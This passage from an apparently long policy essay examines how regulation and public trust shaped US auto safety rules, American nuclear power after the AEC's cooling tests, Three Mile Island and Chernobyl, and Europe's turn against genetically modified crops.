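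A far higher estimate, from the epidemiologist Leon Robertson, is 5.8 million deaths averted between 1968 and 2015, as Jensen reported for FairWarning, but it covers all federal and state road safety policies, including enforcement against drunk driving. Deaths of vehicle occupants fell from 4.61 per 100 million miles in 1960 to 1.25 in 2002, and the agency's 2004 study estimated that they would have fallen to 2.18 without any of the safety technologies. By that estimate, changes in drivers, roads and other conditions explain nearly three-quarters of the fall, but the technologies still made the 2002 rate about 43% lower than it would otherwise have been.

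A safety device can also change how people drive. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers take more risks in safer cars because an accident would harm them less. His main conclusion, quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate". By his account, fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians and others outside them did.

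Suppose that crashes kill 80 car occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, and that newly required safety equipment cuts an occupant's risk of dying in a crash by 20%. If people drive as before, 64 occupants and 20 pedestrians die, which is 16 fewer deaths. If drivers become more reckless and have 19% more crashes, about 76 occupants and 24 pedestrians die. The total is then back to about 100, and the regulation would have saved about four occupants at the expense of about four pedestrians.

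Later researchers mostly found a smaller response. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed to several studies in which belts and the new designs substantially reduced occupants' deaths. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, ran Peltzman's model on richer data and found little or no offsetting. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting but much larger gains from engineering. But Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down?*, concluded that riskier driving left only modest net gains from some policies, though they could not measure it precisely.

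The question is hard to settle partly because most of these tests used aggregate data, as *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* points out. National death totals cannot show whether the same person drives faster after buying a safer car. The evidence supports a partial offset better than a complete one, which suggests that the law reduced harm, though by an uncertain amount.

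It passes the cost test more easily. Simons and colleagues estimate that the standards cost $586 billion over 52 years, including the extra fuel that heavier cars burn. They estimate the benefits at $10.9 trillion, but most of that is the value they place on life and health. The standards saved about $2.27 trillion in economic losses alone, such as medical bills, missed work and damaged property. Even if that figure were three times too high, the benefits would exceed the costs.

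### Why the agency turned to recalls

Congress had expected NHTSA to make carmakers develop safety features they would not otherwise have pursued. Recalls were almost an afterthought, because faulty parts cause few crashes. By the mid-1980s the agency had largely stopped setting important standards and was mainly ordering recalls. Mashaw and Harfst attribute the change to the courts, Congress and the White House, which all made it difficult to set standards and easy to order recalls.

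Carmakers and suppliers could challenge a standard in court before anyone had to comply with it, and the agency lost six of the ten cases that courts decided in its first decade. Judges wanted real-world evidence that a technology was practicable. The agency could hardly supply this for the devices it was supposed to promote, because carmakers had not yet adopted them. It lost cases over its rules on antilock brakes and on "passive restraints", such as airbags, which protect people automatically. Courts were much more favourable to recalls. The agency could prove a defect by showing that a safety-related part had failed in more than a handful of cars, even if nobody had been hurt.

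One of these defeats also led to a backlash against the agency. After a court struck down most of its first passive-restraint rule in 1972, carmakers could still comply by fitting an ignition interlock, which stopped a car from starting until people fastened their seat belts. Drivers who bought 1974 models hated it and flooded Congress with complaints. Safety campaigners estimated that interlocks might save 10,000 lives a year, but Congress banned the agency from requiring them, along with any seat-belt buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds. The agency had not wanted the interlock. Ford had promoted it, and it became an option after Ford officials met President Nixon.

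The same 1974 law strengthened recalls by doubling the fines and making manufacturers repair defects for free. White House economists soon began demanding cost-benefit analyses of new standards, but not of recalls.

Recalls address vehicle defects, which cause few crashes. In a 2008 government survey of 5,471 crashes, investigators attributed only 130, or 2.4%, to the condition of the vehicle, and some of those involved poor maintenance rather than a defect. One statistical study that Mashaw and Harfst cite suggests that recalling a model reduces its accidents by about 10%. But McDonald (2009), in *Do Auto Recalls Benefit the Public?*, concluded that nobody, including the agency, knows whether the benefits justify the costs.

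The law professor Cary Coglianese disputes that the agency retreated from rulemaking. He told a Senate subcommittee in 2013 that it had kept issuing many rules after its court defeats and that recalls had not increased afterward. He accepted that the average number of final rules fell from 49 a year in the agency's first decade to 19 in its second. Mashaw and Harfst reply that most of the later rules did little. By the agency's own figures, about 98% of what the standards added to the cost of a 2001 car came from standards already in force for 1974 models or from later upgrades to two of them. These figures are good evidence that ambitious rulemaking declined, but Coglianese's point about timing leaves more doubt about whether the courts caused the decline.

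Mashaw and Harfst, in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), do not think pressure from carmakers made the agency change course, so this was not regulatory capture in the usual sense. Still, carmakers brought several of the lawsuits, and one executive reportedly said that opposing even minor rules kept regulators from getting to the big ones. The agency began with strong powers and technical expertise, but it could not use them as Congress had intended.

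Seven standards from the early 1970s or before still accounted for 97.5% of the lives that the agency credited its standards with saving in 2002. The early standards also depended on later laws to work well. Fewer than 15% of people wore seat belts in 1983, long after cars had them, but more than 80% did by 2007, largely because states required it.

Since about 2000 the agency has set more standards, but mainly for features that carmakers were already adopting. Electronic stability control, which helps to prevent skids, was in 20% of new cars and 49% of new light trucks by 2007, and the agency required it in all of them starting with the 2012 models. Mashaw and Harfst consider the effect of such rules modest and perhaps illusory, because carmakers might have made the features universal anyway. But Simons and colleagues attribute 69% of the lives saved in 2019 to the standards. They may both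 be partly right, since a rule that only speeds up adoption still saves people who would otherwise have bought one of the last cars without the feature.

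## How did nuclear regulators lose the public's trust, and did the reaction make people safer?

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) lost much of the public's trust in the early 1970s, after it hid the results of tests that cast doubt on a vital safety system. Anger over that episode, and fear after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, probably made existing reactors safer. But they also discouraged utilities from building new ones, and pollution from the coal and gas that utilities burned instead has probably killed more people than the safety improvements saved. Nuclear power's financial trouble also contributed to the slowdown in construction.

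In the fight over car safety, the government confronted an industry. In nuclear power, the regulator itself belonged to the technology elite.

### One agency with two jobs

Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) conflicting duties in 1954, when it ended the government's monopoly on nuclear technology. The agency had to encourage a private nuclear industry and protect the public from it, while continuing to make nuclear weapons. The country did not urgently need the electricity. As Walker (2000) explains in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-1999*, officials mainly feared that other countries, above all the Soviet Union, would develop civilian reactors first. One commissioner, Willard Libby, worried in 1955 that "unnecessary regulation" would stop the technology before it got started.

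The AEC's duty to promote nuclear power soon affected its decisions about safety. In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build an advanced reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, found too little information to be confident that the reactor would be safe there. The commissioners granted a construction permit anyway.

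The AEC also withheld alarming accident estimates. In 1957 it had published a study in which a severe accident killed 3,400 people and did $7 billion of damage. Congress asked for an update in 1964, and the new figures were worse because reactors had become larger. A contractor with very little data could say only that a reactor would have a major accident at most once every 500 years. In *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Wellock (2021) points out that this could mean two major accidents a year with 1,000 reactors running. A second, very optimistic estimate implied that a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had just one. The AEC's staff considered both estimates useless, and the agency never published the update.

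Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown because its radioactive material is still decaying. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the fuel can melt. Engineers had assumed that the containment building, a strong shell around the reactor, would hold in the radioactivity even if the fuel melted. In 1966 they realised that the molten core of a large reactor might break through it. From then on, the public's protection depended mainly on the emergency core cooling system, which was supposed to flood the core before it melted.

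The AEC had little experimental evidence that such systems would work. Its regulatory staff wanted more, but a different division controlled the research money and gave priority to the breeder reactor, which would produce more fuel than it consumed. According to *Containing the Atom* (Walker 1992), annual spending on the safety of ordinary water-cooled reactors fell from more than $30 million in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971. White House budget officials had asked why the agency needed more safety research if it was already licensing reactors as safe. Manufacturers also saw little need for it.

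### The cooling tests

In November and December 1970, researchers at the AEC's test site in Idaho ran four small experiments. They heated a model core electrically, let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. High-pressure steam blocked the emergency water's path, and about 90% of the water flowed out through the break without reaching the core.

The model was a poor copy of a real reactor. Its core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power plant, and it had only one cooling loop, while commercial reactors had two to four. In a real reactor, emergency water might have reached the core through an unbroken loop, but in the model it could easily escape through the break. The tests therefore did not show that real cooling systems would fail. But nobody had expected the result, which meant that engineers' methods of prediction had missed something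 important. One scientist who worked on the tests said the team was fairly sure it could flood a real core but couldn't put a number on the safety margin.

Other experiments, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, suggested that in an accident the metal casing around the fuel might swell more than industry tests had indicated and turn brittle at lower temperatures than manufacturers claimed. Either change could keep water from circulating.

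The AEC had strong reasons to keep these results quiet. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the agency for Congress, was complaining that the AEC licensed plants too slowly. The AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, was trying to win President Nixon's support for the breeder reactor. Harold Price, the director of regulation, assigned a task force to the cooling problem and wanted no public discussion until it reported. The agency did not tell the Joint Committee, although the law required it to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". After two committee members heard about the problem on a visit to Idaho, Seaborg hurriedly wrote to the committee's chairman. The Washington Post put the story on its front page on 26 May 1971.

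On 19 June, before the task force had finished, the AEC issued interim rules. They limited the temperature of the fuel casing in an accident to 2,300°F and required manufacturers to assume that the reactor would lose any emergency water injected while the original coolant was still rushing out. Some plants would have to cut power, by an estimated 2% at one reactor in New York and 7 or 8% at two in Florida. The AEC had issued the rules so quickly largely to keep licensing on schedule and calm the public, though the rules were not lax. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded in 1969 to oppose the misuse of technology in the Vietnam War and the arms race, called for a halt to new operating licences. Some scientists at Oak Ridge also privately doubted the rules.

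Walker was the official historian of the AEC's successor, but he had full access to its records. He concludes that the AEC "panicked" and turned a technical question into a "public relations disaster", and adds that researchers eventually resolved the technical problems. If so, the AEC hid a risk smaller than its critics feared, and hiding it did more damage than the test results would have.

The AEC also lost trust for reasons other than the tests. Environmentalists had been attacking it since the late 1960s over the hot water that plants discharged into rivers and the radiation they were allowed to release. In July 1971 a federal court ruled that the agency had made a "mockery" of a new law on environmental reviews. The Vietnam War had also made many Americans suspicious of the government in general. After one debate, a student said of a radiation expert from a national laboratory, "We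 can't believe him. He works for the government."

### What the hearings and the split changed

The AEC opened public hearings in January 1972, hoping to settle the cooling question for all plants at once. The hearings took 135 days over a year and a half and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. Wellock writes that opponents accused the agency of stifling a staff witness who disagreed with its position. The final rule made what Walker calls small but important revisions to the interim one, so the hearings evidently hurt the AEC's reputation more than they changed its standards.

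In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC. It gave the job of promoting nuclear power to a new energy research agency and the job of regulating it to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975. Critics had long argued that one agency shouldn't do both, and distrust of the AEC made the split easier to justify. But the Arab oil embargo of 1973 gave the plan much of its urgency, and Nixon wanted a separate regulator partly because he thought it would license plants faster.

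The NRC carried on the same licensing work. The main difference was that officials who promoted reactors could no longer overrule its safety judgements. The split did not by itself ensure that the new agency was looking for the right dangers.

### Three Mile Island and the industry's own inspectors

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, began with a relief valve that stuck open and let cooling water escape. The emergency cooling system started as designed, but the operators misread their instruments and cut its flow to a trickle, and about half the core melted. The containment building held. By one estimate, only 14 or 15 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, out of 66 million in the reactor.

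The AEC and its critics had spent years arguing about a sudden break in a large pipe, but a small fault and human error destroyed the reactor at Three Mile Island. Wellock notes that General Electric, which made reactors, had warned in the 1960s that the AEC was overlooking small mishaps that could lead to a serious accident. The AEC's last big study of accident risks, published in 1975, had also identified weaknesses of the kind that led to Three Mile Island. But flawed calculations and misleading comparisons had discredited the study, and the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the summary two months before the accident. Similar valve failures had occurred at other plants, but nobody had collected the reports and passed on the lesson.

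President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the accident at Three Mile Island. In October 1979 the commission reported that people were more to blame than equipment. The operators were badly trained, the control room was confusing, and the NRC had focused on equipment and neglected the people running it. The commission considered mental stress the accident's main effect on health. It recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator, but Carter kept five commissioners and gave their chairman more power.

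The NRC set new requirements for training and testing operators, stationed at least two inspectors at every plant and created an office to study problems reported at operating reactors. It also required evacuation plans for the area within ten miles of each plant. These changes dealt with what had gone wrong much better than the cooling rules would have.

The utilities responded by creating their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in December 1979, because another accident at a badly run plant could shut down well-run ones too. INPO sends teams to each plant, including experienced staff borrowed from other utilities. They watch how people work, compare the plant with the industry's best and grade it. INPO shares the grades with utility executives, so the head of a poorly run plant has to face his peers, and a poor grade can also raise the plant's insurance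 costs. The reports aren't public, which helps plant staff speak frankly but also prevents outsiders from checking whether INPO is too lenient.

Pressure from peers worked much better at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania once a government agency had closed it. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC ordered the reactors shut after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that management was at fault, and the company's top executives soon left.

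### Did American plants become safer?

The available measures of reactor performance improved. The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and around one a year by the mid-1990s. Reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and have produced about 90% since the early 2000s. No American power reactor has had a core meltdown since Three Mile Island.

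Most of the comparable figures begin around 1980, so they show little about the trend before the accident. Shutdowns are also only a rough guide to the risk of a disaster, which is too rare to measure directly. Companies had another reason to improve, because a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) summarises research which found that exposing plants to market competition in the late 1990s made them more efficient without any detectable loss of safety.

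Poor maintenance also remained a problem for years. In 1985 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost its entire supply of feedwater, the water that carries heat away from the reactor, after pumps failed, including backup pumps that nobody had tested or maintained. The NRC estimated that year that poor maintenance had directly caused more than 35% of the abnormal occurrences it had reported to Congress over a decade. It did not issue a maintenance rule until 1991, when the industry was still objecting that none was necessary.

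Still, the reforms after 1979 targeted training, small faults and the sharing of experience, and performance improved afterward. The reforms probably explain a good part of that improvement, although no study can neatly separate the effects of the NRC, INPO and the pursuit of profit.

### Why utilities stopped ordering reactors

American utilities stopped ordering reactors in 1978, the year before Three Mile Island, and later cancelled every reactor they had ordered since 1973. The accident therefore cannot have caused the collapse in orders, though it may have helped prevent a recovery.

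One cause was slower growth in demand. In the 1960s the country's electricity use grew roughly 7% a year, doubling about every ten years. After the 1973 oil shock, growth fell to around 3% a year, a rate that raises demand by only 34% in ten years. A utility that had planned for demand to double had therefore ordered far too many plants.

Interest rates also rose steeply, which hurts nuclear power more than most industries because nearly all the money goes on construction. A utility that borrows $1 billion at 6% three years before a reactor opens owes $1.19 billion by opening day. At 12%, it owes $1.40 billion. If the rate stays at 6% but delays stretch the loan to six years, it owes $1.42 billion. With both the higher rate and the delay, it owes $1.97 billion, or $780 million more than in the first case. More than 40% of that increase arises only when the two happen together, so there is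 no single correct way to divide the blame between regulatory delays and higher interest rates.

Construction also became much more expensive. Walker compares two plants in New England. Yankee Rowe, which got its operating licence in 1960, cost about $39 million for 175 megawatts. Seabrook, licensed in 1990, cost more than $6 billion for 1,150 megawatts. The cost per kilowatt rose from about $220 to about $5,200, roughly 23 times as much. Consumer prices rose a little over fourfold in the same period, so the real increase was about fivefold.

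Costs were climbing well before Three Mile Island. Jessica Lovering and colleagues found in 2016 that real construction costs nearly tripled between reactors begun in 1967 and those begun in 1972, counting only reactors finished before the accident. Regulation was part of the reason. A 2020 study by Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology attributed more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs such as engineering and the supervision of labour. Safety rules explained only part of the rising cost of containment buildings. But regulation can also raise indirect costs, because a new requirement in the middle of construction can mean redesigning parts of a plant and paying workers to wait.

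Some of those requirements came out of the distrust of the early 1970s, so the effects of the backlash began before 1979. The effect is clear at two plants. Officials in New York refused to help plan an evacuation around the Shoreham plant on Long Island, and its owner eventually agreed never to operate it. Largely because of Chernobyl, Massachusetts refused to take part in planning for Seabrook, just across the state line in New Hampshire. The NRC changed its rules so that a utility could submit its own plan, and Seabrook opened 17 years after its owners applied for a construction permit.

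### Chernobyl and the coal lobby

On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine lost control of a reactor after turning off its safety systems for a test. The reactor exploded and burned, and it had no containment building to hold in the radioactivity. Soviet authorities waited 36 hours to tell local people. In Finland, the share of people with a positive view of nuclear power fell from 35% to 22%. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum the next year, which led the country to close its plants and ban new ones (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

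Makarin and colleagues ask whether coal, oil and gas interests took advantage of this fear. Their preliminary draft covers 34 countries that have had nuclear plants. After Chernobyl, the average country added 0.3 fewer reactors a year than before, and the average democracy added 0.7 fewer.

This compares the years before Chernobyl with the years after it, so anything else that changed in the mid-1980s could account for some of the fall. This is a particular problem for the United States, where reactors that opened in the 1980s came from orders placed by 1973. The number in operation kept rising for years after utilities stopped ordering, then levelled off when the last of the old orders were finished. Chernobyl happened at about that time, but there were no new American orders for it to stop. It may have delayed or stopped plants already under construction and discouraged utilities from ordering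 again. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian 2023), an earlier version of the paper, attributes the slowdown mainly to longer construction delays in democracies.

The political evidence is more original. The researchers identified 381 fossil-fuel companies that donated to candidates for Congress between 1979 and 2014. Compared with other companies, their donations rose by about 40% in the 1986 election cycle and by about 49% over the following decade. These estimates are shaky, because neither is statistically significant at the usual 5% level and there was no clear increase among companies that donated anything in a given cycle. There is firmer evidence that the share of fossil-fuel companies donating at all rose, by about four percentage points.

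Votes in Congress also changed. Before Chernobyl, members who received more fossil-fuel money were not significantly less likely to vote for nuclear power. Afterwards they were, even in comparisons of the same member at different times, and the change was concentrated in close votes. This doesn't prove that the money bought the votes. Companies may have given more to members who were already turning against nuclear power, perhaps because their own voters were.

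In Britain, the miners' unions had an interest in opposing nuclear power. They had just lost a long strike against a government that wanted nuclear power partly to reduce its dependence on coal. The unions openly sponsored some Labour members of Parliament. After Chernobyl, these members increased their anti-nuclear speeches by about one and a half per member per year more than their colleagues did. The average member of Parliament gave one such speech every four years. The sponsored members did not speak more about health or clean water, and members sponsored by other unions did not give more anti-nuclear speeches, so a general concern for safety is an unlikely explanation.

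This is the coalition of Baptists and bootleggers again, with frightened citizens supplying the moral case and coal interests supplying money and speeches. The study is convincing that rival industries exploited the accident, but less convincing that they changed how many reactors were built, because a central board, not Parliament, made most of Britain's decisions on nuclear power, and American utilities had given up ordering reactors for other reasons.

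### Deaths from the fuels that replaced nuclear power

Fossil fuels kill people through air pollution even when there is no accident. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* cites a 2010 study by the US National Research Council, which estimated that replacing all 104 American reactors with coal plants in 2005 would have caused thousands of additional early deaths a year. The AEC's 1957 study estimated that a severe reactor accident would kill 3,400 people. The coal plants would have caused about that many deaths every year or two. Later reactors were larger and could have killed more people, but an accident ten times as deadly would have had to happen every decade or two to match the deaths from coal.

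Makarin and colleagues estimate that 318 million years of life were lost because nuclear power grew more slowly after Chernobyl. Using satellite measurements of haze, they found that the air over the nearest city became clearer after a nuclear plant opened, which they converted into about 816,000 years of life saved per plant. They then multiplied the drop in annual growth, 0.3 reactors per country, by 34 countries and 38 years to get about 389 missing reactors. Multiplying that by 816,000 gives about 318 million.

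They rightly warn readers not to take this figure literally. It assumes that the number of reactors would have kept growing at the old pace for 38 years. The satellite data start only in 2001, when a new reactor might have replaced a different amount of fossil fuel than in the 1980s. The calculation also seems to mix units, because it multiplies the number of missing reactors by the benefit of a whole plant, and many plants have several reactors. With two reactors per plant, the total would be half as large.

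The American part of the estimate, 141 million years of life, is the hardest to believe. If each early death shortens a life by ten years, it implies about 370,000 deaths a year from 173 missing reactors. The National Research Council expected only thousands from replacing 104. Coal plants were dirtier in the 1980s than in 2005, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, attribute 2.3 million early deaths to the American slowdown but blame it on Three Mile Island. They assume the country would otherwise have come close to an official goal of 1,000 reactors by 2000. The two papers blame different accidents for largely the same missing reactors, so adding their estimates together would count much of the same harm twice.

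Makarin and colleagues suggest, more cautiously, that a public that rejected new plants for safety's sake may also have ended up with riskier ones. Because democracies built so few new reactors, they kept old ones running longer. Their reactors became almost four years older on average relative to those in other countries, and records of past incidents suggest that older reactors and older designs have more accidents. But the prediction uses only a reactor's age and the generation of its design, so it leaves out improvements in training and inspection, and American plants had fewer emergency shutdowns as they aged.

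Germany is stronger evidence of substitution because its government closed working plants, so construction costs and interest rates can't explain the loss of nuclear power. The government shut about half of the country's reactors after the accident at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011. As Makarin and colleagues report, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha found in 2022 that power companies replaced the lost electricity by burning more fossil fuel, which increased air pollution near the plants that burned it. They estimated that this cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from early deaths. These deaths are still modelled, but estimating them is a much narrower problem than estimating how many reactors the world would have built since 1986.

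In Japan the distrust was well founded. The agency that regulated reactors belonged to the ministry that promoted them, an arrangement much like the AEC's, and a parliamentary inquiry blamed the disaster on collusion between officials and the power company. Japan created a more independent regulator in 2012. But it also shut down its other reactors, and the imported fuel that replaced them made electricity more expensive. The economist Matthew Neidell and two co-authors estimated that higher prices led people in 21 large cities to use less heating, and that about 1,280 more of them died in cold weather between 2011 and 2014 as a result. The estimate excludes deaths from air pollution, and it depends on separating the effect of prices from other changes after the earthquake and tsunami, including campaigns to save electricity.

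### Safer plants, but more harm overall

For safety inside the plants, the American rules do fairly well on the five tests. Accidents and near misses appear to have become less likely. The first rules fitted the hazard badly, but those written after Three Mile Island fitted it much better. The NRC was more independent than the AEC, and INPO gave the industry expertise that government inspectors might lack. The cost is harder to judge, because better-run reactors produced more electricity, which paid for some of the improvements, but changing the requirements for half-built plants was an expensive way to make them safer.

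The result was much worse when measured by total harm, because nobody was responsible for limiting it. The NRC's job was to make sure that reactors were safe, not to consider what a utility would burn if it gave up on building one, so it could do its job well and still leave the country worse off. Equally strict rules for coal would have led to a different result, but the controls that eventually cut deaths from American coal plants came decades later.

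A more trusting public would not necessarily have been better off. Without outside pressure, the AEC might have kept neglecting its cooling research, and a worse accident than Three Mile Island could have ended the industry. The heaviest losses came from closing or abandoning plants, not from training operators or testing pumps.

### How long did the rules last?

Much of the system built after 1974 lasted about half a century, but the US government is now loosening it. War in the Middle East has added to a worldwide revival of interest in nuclear power (Leicester, Corbet and Bonaparte, *More countries are turning to nuclear power*, 2026). In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the NRC to speed up its work, and President Trump went further with an executive order in May 2025.

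In July 2026, the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of licensing, described in Patel's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026). In October it finalised a rule intended to complete most contested hearings in about a year and the simplest in six months, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). Hearings will now run alongside the staff's technical review instead of starting after it. The rule does not change the safety standards that applicants must meet.

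In November the NRC also narrowed the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the panel that had pressed the AEC to investigate core melting in the 1960s. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the committee will now concentrate on new designs and on issues that are important for safety. The change, which the committee's chairman supports, could free experts from routine work, but it is difficult to decide in advance which issues are important, and few people before 1979 would have included a stuck valve.

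Reactors can be safe even with faster reviews, and faster reviews could reduce total harm if they lead to nuclear plants that replace coal. The regulator's independence is a more serious concern. According to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*, the executive order directs the NRC to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power. That is close to the double duty of promoting and regulating nuclear power that Congress ended in 1974. A few weeks after the order, Trump fired one of the commissioners, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause. In *When Power Becomes a Liability*, jlovering quotes a member of the administration's cost-cutting team, who was working on nuclear rules, as saying to assume that the NRC would do "whatever we tell the NRC to do".

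## Why did Europe turn against genetically modified crops, and did its rules protect anyone?

Europeans turned against genetically modified (GM) crops in the late 1990s, even though there had been no accident like Three Mile Island. Many already distrusted the officials and companies who vouched for the crops, and the first large shipments arrived unlabelled and mixed into ordinary food. Campaigners, supermarkets and a few governments turned this distrust into a halt on new approvals. The strict rules that followed gave shoppers more control over what they ate but probably did little for their health, because scientists have found no sign that GM crops sold elsewhere harmed the people who ate them.

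### The crops and the mad cow crisis

Plant breeders have always changed crops by crossing them, whereas genetic modification inserts chosen genes, often from another species. Monsanto, an American chemical and seed company, put a bacterial gene into soya so that it would survive the weedkiller glyphosate, which Monsanto also sold. A farmer could then spray the whole field and kill only the weeds. Several companies gave maize a gene from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt), which makes the plant poisonous to certain caterpillars. American farmers began planting both crops on a large scale in 1996, and by 2000 more than half the country's soya was genetically modified. Farmers and seed companies got most of the benefits, while shoppers got food that tasted and cost much the same as before.

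American and European law already differed. In 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration decided that a GM food needed no special label unless it differed from the ordinary version in some important way, such as containing a new allergen. The European Union had made GM organisms a separate legal category in 1990 and required companies to get permission to test or sell them. Even so, Europe seemed ready to accept the crops until 1996, according to *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (Marris, Wynne and colleagues, 2001).

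Genetically modified crops came to Europe at a very bad time. British ministers had spent years assuring people that they could not catch mad cow disease (BSE) from beef, and in 1990 the agriculture minister had offered his young daughter a hamburger in front of the cameras. In March 1996 the government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected cattle. The disease eventually killed 178 people in Britain. An official inquiry later concluded that ministers had not lied, since they had believed the risk was remote, but that their campaign of reassurance had been a mistake.

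Two weeks after the government's admission, the European Commission authorised imports of Monsanto's GM soya. The first cargoes arrived that November, and the environmental group Greenpeace launched a campaign against them across Europe. American exporters had mixed GM soya with ordinary soya, so food companies couldn't easily avoid it and shoppers couldn't tell which products contained it. The EU did not require labels on food made from it until November 1997.

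Two large British supermarkets were meanwhile selling a clearly labelled paste made from GM tomatoes, and it sold well. This suggests that British shoppers had no fixed objection to GM food in 1996. But the paste was also cheap, so its success doesn't prove that labels would have made the soya acceptable.

### What people distrusted

In an EU-funded study, Marris and colleagues held 55 focus groups in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain between September 1998 and October 1999. People made much the same arguments across groups and countries, although the researchers had recruited groups they thought would disagree and had expected the countries to differ too.

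Few participants knew much about genetics. They reasoned mostly from what they had seen companies and governments do, and they treated BSE as typical of official behaviour. They had concluded from that and other affairs that officials deny uncertainty, delay until a scandal forces them to act, and then enforce the rules badly. They did not demand zero risk, but they distrusted anyone who claimed there was no uncertainty.

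Most were ambivalent about the crops. They liked the idea of using fewer pesticides or helping poor farmers but doubted either would happen, and they saw the industry's promise to "feed the world" as a manipulative sales pitch. They were more favourable to GM medicines because patients need medicines, doctors explain the side effects, and somebody monitors patients for harm afterwards. GM food seemed to offer them nothing they needed, and it had reached the shops before anyone told them about it.

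Focus groups can show how people reason, but not how many people reason that way. The researchers also had to interpret the conversations, and one of them, Brian Wynne, had argued for years that experts mistake reasonable distrust for ignorance. Surveys give his view some support. *Biotechnology and the European public* found in a November 1999 survey that Europeans had grown more hostile to GM food but still supported medical uses of biotechnology, so they weren't simply rejecting the science. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) cites several studies in which people who trusted scientists and regulators accepted GM food more readily. These are correlations, and people who already dislike GM food may come to distrust those selling it.

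Distrust alone also can't explain when and where the controversy broke out. Participants made the same arguments in Spain, where there was little public debate, as in Britain, where the debate became fierce halfway through the study. Americans had doubts too. Zhang and Dafoe cite a 2016 survey in which only 19% of them thought scientists understood the health effects of GM food very well. So the distrust seems to have been latent, and it took events and organisations to turn it into a backlash.

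### Monsanto, the supermarkets and the halt

One such event was Monsanto's own £1 million advertising campaign, which began in British newspapers in June 1998, with a similar one in France. The advertisements presented the company as open to debate and gave its critics' contact details. In 1999 Britain's advertising regulator ruled that some of their claims were misleading.

A leaked report by Monsanto's pollster, Stanley Greenberg, described a collapse in support. The share of British people with negative feelings about GM food had risen from 38% in autumn 1997 to 44% just before the campaign, and reached 51% that autumn. The campaign failed to win people over, but opinion was already worsening before it started. Another possible cause of the second rise was a television appearance in August 1998, in which the scientist Árpád Pusztai said that GM potatoes had harmed rats in his laboratory.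 His institute suspended him, and the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, later judged his experiments too flawed to support any conclusion. The suspension nevertheless looked like an attempt to silence him. After a group of scientists protested about his treatment in February 1999, GM food was headline news for months.

That October, Monsanto's chief executive, Robert Shapiro, told a Greenpeace conference that the company had probably "irritated and antagonized more people than we have persuaded".

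By then the supermarkets had decided to drop GM food, after customers flooded their telephone lines with complaints. By July 1999 three major British chains had withdrawn all products containing GM ingredients, first from their own brands and then from the rest of their shelves. Most other large British food retailers followed. The political scientists Thomas Bernauer and Erika Meins argued in 2003 that this split in the industry was decisive. A few chains controlled much of Europe's food retailing, so campaigners needed to frighten only a few companies with valuable brands. In the United States, food manufacturers, farmers and seed companies stayed united.

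Governments followed a similar course. In June 1996, France was the only EU country willing to vote for a GM maize called Bt176. The Commission approved it anyway in December. EU law allowed this unless all the governments agreed on an alternative. Austria, Luxembourg and, briefly, Italy responded by banning the maize at home. In June 1999, France, Italy, Greece, Denmark and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for tracing and labelling GM products.

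These five countries held 30 of the 87 votes in the EU's Council of Ministers, and an approval needed 62. The other ten had 57, so they couldn't approve a crop even if they all agreed. The Commission could in principle have forced approvals through again, but it chose not to after the reaction to Bt176. It had issued none since April 1998, and the halt lasted until May 2004.

Charlie, a researcher who compared several protest movements for the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that protests raised the probability of the halt by 30 to 50 percentage points. He spent only a few hours on each case and had joined protests himself, so the figure is little more than an informed guess. More usefully, he observes that activists had been organising since the 1980s, well before the events that made them influential. They were ready when the ships arrived, much as Viviane Reding had a privacy bill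 ready when Edward Snowden went public.

### Was Europe protecting its farmers?

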